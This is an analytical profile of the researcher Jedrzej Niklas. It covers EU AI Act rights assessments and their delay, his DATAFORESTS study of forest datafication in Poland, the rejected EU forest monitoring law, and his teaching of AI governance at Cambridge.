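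The duty of public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights is the best evidence that critics still had influence. Gill-Pedro (2025) recounts in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the Commission left this duty out of its proposal, to the dismay of civil society groups. The European Parliament added it for everyone who uses a high-risk system. After negotiations with member states, it applied mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

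Under Article 27, a public body must make the assessment before it starts using most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. It must describe how, why and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm could result, and how it will handle oversight and risk. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

Since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes social security and health care, an office could use the assessment to examine the problems in the Dutch case, but little would force it to do so thoroughly. Disability campaigners criticised the final text for not requiring meaningful engagement with the people concerned, and legal scholars found it unclear what a proper assessment involves. The assessment is the kind of procedural safeguard that Niklas and Dencik had described.

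Gill-Pedro is more hopeful, and reads Article 27 as setting only a minimum, so that member states can require deeper assessments and their public bodies can decide against using AI without breaching EU market law. If that is correct, a job centre could legally decide not to use AI, the option engineers were meant to consider at the 2020 conference session. But it would need the expertise and the will to do so, and the Polish ministry defended its scoring system until the government dropped it.

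### The delay and the case for regulating by risk

Public bodies do not yet have to comply with any of these high-risk rules. The rules for welfare were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The main reason was that companies had no standards to follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Member states were also slow to set up supervision. Because the system relies so heavily on technical standards, the bodies that write them can delay the protection of rights even when no one has decided against it.

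The same amendment lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only companies that provide high-risk systems could do this. The permission now also covers organisations that use such systems, including public bodies, and extends to other AI systems. The preamble gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services. The change partly meets the demand for equality data that Niklas had heard from anti-discrimination groups. It also fits the 2024 paper's account, since it again treats discrimination as something to find in the data and correct.

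The European Commission argues for regulating AI according to risk. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, according to *AI Act*, its online guide to the law, so strict duties should apply only where serious harm is possible. People often cannot find out why a system produced a particular result, and someone whose benefit claim fails may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair.

This argument is particularly strong for welfare, because a check before use protects even people who would never have complained. Specific duties are also easier to enforce than a general demand for social justice. And the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market, which would be a poor basis for deciding how generous a country's benefits should be.

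Business-minded critics think the Act already demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the amendment largely cosmetic because it postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Heavy duties could deter a public office from buying useful software, though critics of automated welfare might reply that deterring some purchases is a benefit.

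The Act would probably not have covered the Polish job centres' software, the system that made Niklas's name. The law covers software that infers how to produce its results, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The job centres' software only added up fixed points, so they could have used it without an assessment under Article 27, but a machine-learning system that did the same job more accurately would have needed one.

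## After Cardiff: forest data in Warsaw and teaching AI ethics at Cambridge

In 2022 Niklas returned to Warsaw to study how data technologies were changing how Poland governs its public forests. The project, DATAFORESTS, ran until 2024 at the Institute of Philosophy and Sociology of the Polish Academy of Sciences.

The Polish Academy of Sciences' PASIFIC fellowship programme paid for Niklas's research in Warsaw, with money from the European Union and the Polish science ministry. Fellows had 24 months, a salary of about €2,500 a month after tax and a research budget of up to €93,000, according to the academy's *Ending the PASIFIC Programme* (2025). Niklas won a place in the first call. There were about ten applicants per place, according to the academy's *Results of the first PASIFIC Call have been announced*. People of any nationality could apply if they had not lived or worked in Poland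 for more than 12 months in the three years before the deadline. Niklas had held posts in Britain since 2017.

His mentor was Krzysztof Niedziałkowski, who studies forest politics. *Hands off our forests!* (Niedziałkowski, Konczal and Mielewczyk, 2024) examines how authoritarian rule affected Polish forest policy at the time of the European Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate and environmental measures.

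### From welfare offices to forests

Satellite monitoring is a good example of datafication. A satellite records the light a forest reflects, and software compares the image with an older one and marks any patch that has lost its trees. An agency then looks for a felling permit and, if it finds none, sends an inspector. The patch has become a record that officials can act on before any of them has seen the place. Someone also had to decide what counts as a loss, since storms, fires and loggers can all leave gaps in the trees, and that decision affects who gets a visit.

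In an article for the LSE's media blog, Niklas described how Brazil takes this further. Its AI models combine satellite data with other information, such as historical and crime data, to predict where and when deforestation might occur, so that the authorities can act before the trees are cut down.

According to the project abstract on the institute's website, forests were chosen because researchers already knew a lot about data technologies in smart cities and social media, but much less about their use in decisions on conservation, wildfires and logging. The abstract says these technologies promised greater efficiency, but could also make government less transparent and accountable and restrict citizens' rights. The programme's page on the project, the Polish Academy of Sciences' *DATAFORESTS*, adds that research on datafication often leaves out central and eastern Europe and needs a better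 theory of the state. Neither page gives a personal reason for the move.

The new subject was closer to the old one than it looks, because a job centre that sorts people into profiles and a forestry office that classifies trees are both public bodies acting on categories that someone designed. The legal position differs, though, since an unemployed person has rights over their personal data and a record of a tree is usually not personal data.

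Niklas looked instead to the right to environmental information. Protests and court cases after disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl led to laws in the 1990s, including the Aarhus Convention, that opened environmental records to the public. He expected that AI systems would have to comply with these laws, but thought it was an open question how this would work in practice. The Panoptykon Foundation had relied on a similar right when it sued to obtain the job centres' scoring rules.

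DATAFORESTS mainly examined how datafication changes the public governance of forests and how data technologies change the goals, work and outlook of the "environmental state", roughly the parts of government responsible for nature. Niklas used interviews, field observation, workshops, legal research, and analysis of documents and public debate. He travelled through forests in many countries and talked to foresters and activists, according to the Polish Academy of Sciences, which made a short film about the work.

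### What the project found

The main account of the results is a short summary in a brochure from the Polish Academy of Sciences (2025). It mentions journal submissions but gives no titles, and no journal article from the project has been found.

One finding is that foresters can begin to track individual trees with satellite images, drones and AI, whereas they used to monitor broad areas. To make use of this, they would need new technical skills, and the authorities would have to update key documents such as Forest Management Plans.

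Another finding is that Polish environmental groups have built their own platforms and tools for displaying forest data, which they use to challenge the state's account of the forests, demand transparency and protect ecologically valuable areas. Foresters concentrate on managing a resource, while activists want to protect biodiversity, so the two sides can agree on how many trees a forest has and still disagree about its purpose. Niklas calls this activist use of data "data ecopolitics".

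These groups seem much more at ease with technology than most of the campaigners Niklas had interviewed at the LSE. This may be partly because a study of forest data tends to find the activists who work with it. Maps of logging are also easier to use in a campaign than the internal workings of a welfare system.

The project's main proposal is "responsiveness", a framework for bringing AI into environmental governance. Under this framework, institutions that adopt these technologies should engage with different voices in society, which the brochure describes as "empathetic perception and resolute engagement". This is hard to object to, but it is also hard to apply when people disagree. If a forestry office wants to fell an old stand and local activists want to keep it, listening carefully to both sides does not determine whether the trees should be felled. The summary gives no example of an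 institution that has used the framework.

It also doesn't give the number of people Niklas interviewed or the groups and offices they came from. It is reasonable evidence that some Polish activists use data this way, but it can't show how common the practice is or how often the practice changes logging decisions.

Niklas's article for the LSE blog is presented as an account of some of the findings, but it draws largely on other people's research and on examples from outside Poland. Its most useful argument is about gaps in environmental data. Collecting data takes electricity, internet access and money, so some regions and species are poorly represented. Observers may then declare a species extinct too early, and conservation stops while the last animals are still alive. Conservationists call this the Romeo error, because Romeo kills himself when he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead.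 Farming tools trained on data about European or American soils and crops have a similar problem if farmers use them elsewhere.

Better data would help with these problems, but not with everything Niklas criticises. Many tools against the illegal wildlife trade, for example, focus more on poachers than on the rest of the supply chain. Niklas warned that such militarised conservation can harm local communities, and more accurate surveillance of poachers would not change that approach. He and Gangadharan had made a similar point about fairer algorithms.

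The article also discusses how trade secrets can make a system harder to examine, and how technology firms that fund conservation may favour problems that suit their business. *Reworking the political in digital forests*, an academic article on the same subject, puts less weight on the novelty of digital tools and describes them as building on older techniques of forest management shaped by colonial governance, expert science and economic growth.

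Niklas's point about energy is a weaker argument against conservation technology. Data centres used almost a fifth of Ireland's electricity, but that figure covers everything they do, and forest monitoring is presumably a tiny part of it. The observation that drones, cameras and sensors can stress animals and disrupt their breeding is more directly relevant to conservation.

### The EU's forest monitoring law

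In 2023 the European Commission proposed a law that would have made member states collect and report comparable data on their forests. It would have combined satellite images with national inventories to track fires, pests, drought and other changes. In *Translating green goals into digital means*, a paper for a July 2024 conference panel, Niklas (2024) used the proposal to study what happens when officials turn environmental goals into digital systems.

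The paper draws on work about the "politics of translation", which treats putting a policy into practice as itself a political process. A goal such as protecting forests had to become data standards, compatible databases and satellite measurements. Niklas argued that this process brought out conflicts between conservation, the economic use of forests and control over data. Member states resisted standardised EU monitoring because they worried about national sovereignty and who would control knowledge of their forests.

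They might understandably worry, because a government that produces its own forest statistics has some say over what to measure and how to present it. With common satellite data, the Commission or a campaign group could check the government's account against an independent one, which environmentalists would say is the purpose of the law.

After Niklas presented the paper, agriculture ministers agreed on a much reduced version of the proposal on 24 June 2025. The Commission objected that the changes deprived the law of its "raison d'être", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts a streamlined negotiating position on forest monitoring framework*. Austria, Finland, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden attached a joint statement to the ministers' decision (Council of the EU, 2025).

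The European Parliament then rejected the proposal altogether on 21 October 2025. The vote was 370 to 264, with nine abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs reject European Commission's proposal on forest monitoring framework*. Within hours, the Commission published its 2026 work programme, which listed the proposal for withdrawal. In its *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026), the Commission regretted the vote but said it justified withdrawing the proposal. Parliament and the member states could still comment before the Commission made its final decision.

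Sovereignty was part of the case against the law. The centre-right EPP Group's *Stop bureaucracy that does not protect forests*, a statement welcoming a vote against the proposal, called forests "a national competence". That claim was disputable because the Commission had based the proposal on the EU's power to make environmental law.

But opponents complained at least as much about paperwork. Pacheco (2025), in *EU lawmakers cut down proposed forest health data collection law*, quotes the EPP's negotiator, Alexander Bernhuber, as saying that foresters, farmers and member states "would have been buried under excessive paperwork". Forest owners argued that the law overlapped with existing systems and added little. A government could accept the EU's right to the data and still share these objections.

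Supporters replied that the existing systems were not good enough. Marta Temido, a Portuguese socialist who worked on the law, said that rejecting data sharing and satellite data on tree loss had made it almost impossible to detect threats early. Kelsey Perlman of the forest campaign group Fern suggested that showing where people cut down trees had become "too politically threatening".

Perlman's explanation is close to Niklas's point about the control of knowledge. The law's defeat fits Niklas's account of the conflict, but complaints about cost might have been enough to defeat it even without concerns about sovereignty. Niklas's recommendation was too general to give negotiators much help in deciding what data a country should have to share. He called for a more refined approach that recognised how hard it is to align digital strategies with green goals.

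### Teaching at Cambridge

Niklas began teaching at Cambridge before leaving the Polish Academy of Sciences. By August 2024, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed him as a Teaching Fellow on its master's course in AI Ethics and Society. By May 2025, he was a Senior Teaching Associate at the university's Institute of Continuing Education, now called Professional and Continuing Education. He still had that title in July 2026, according to his Cambridge staff profile, *Mr Jedrzej Niklas*.

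The course takes two years part-time and admits 40 to 60 students a year, many of them professionals in law, policy, technology or civil society. They study online and spend four separate weeks in Cambridge. First-year modules cover the history and technical basis of AI, its ethical and social challenges, and its governance. In the second year, students learn research methods from several disciplines and write a 15,000-word dissertation worth half the final grade.

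Niklas leads the governance module. Students compare AI policies from around the world and examine codes of ethics, impact assessments and ethical design methods, according to the University of Cambridge's *Residentials in Cambridge*. They also study activism and civil society, where Niklas began his career.

*Teaching AI Governance Expertise*, Niklas's (2025) slides for a seminar that November, explains how he teaches the subject. In one exercise, students build an imaginary expert in AI governance by choosing from attributes such as skill, legitimacy, recognition and lived experience. Because they can't choose every attribute, they soon find that every kind of expert has limits. An engineer may understand a model thoroughly but have no authority to stop an office from using it, while a regulator may have that authority without understanding the model well.

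Niklas calls his approach "problem-opening, not problem solving". Before trying to fix an ethical problem, students ask why people describe it in a particular way and whose interests that description serves. If a welfare office is worried about fraud, students might ask why it is looking for dishonest claimants and not for eligible people who never claim. Niklas also tells students that governance happens in everyday decisions such as reports, consultations and policy drafts, and not only in Brussels or Silicon Valley. In the Polish job centres, for example, much depended on the local staff.

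However, professionals often have to decide by a deadline. A civil servant who must approve or reject a system next week can't keep the question open for long, although one who has thought about the framing may notice that rejecting the system is an option. The slides set out what Niklas wants students to learn, but include no evidence of whether they act differently afterwards.

The slides place the course in a contested field that includes AI ethics, responsible AI, critical AI and AI safety. No statement by Niklas since 2023 on general-purpose AI, AI safety or catastrophic risk has turned up, apart from that mention of AI safety and the remarks on energy use in the conservation article.

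Alongside teaching, Niklas advises on grant-making strategies on data justice and the politics of AI governance, though the university does not name the funder. The role may give him some influence over funders, to whom he and Gangadharan addressed some of their recommendations in 2018.
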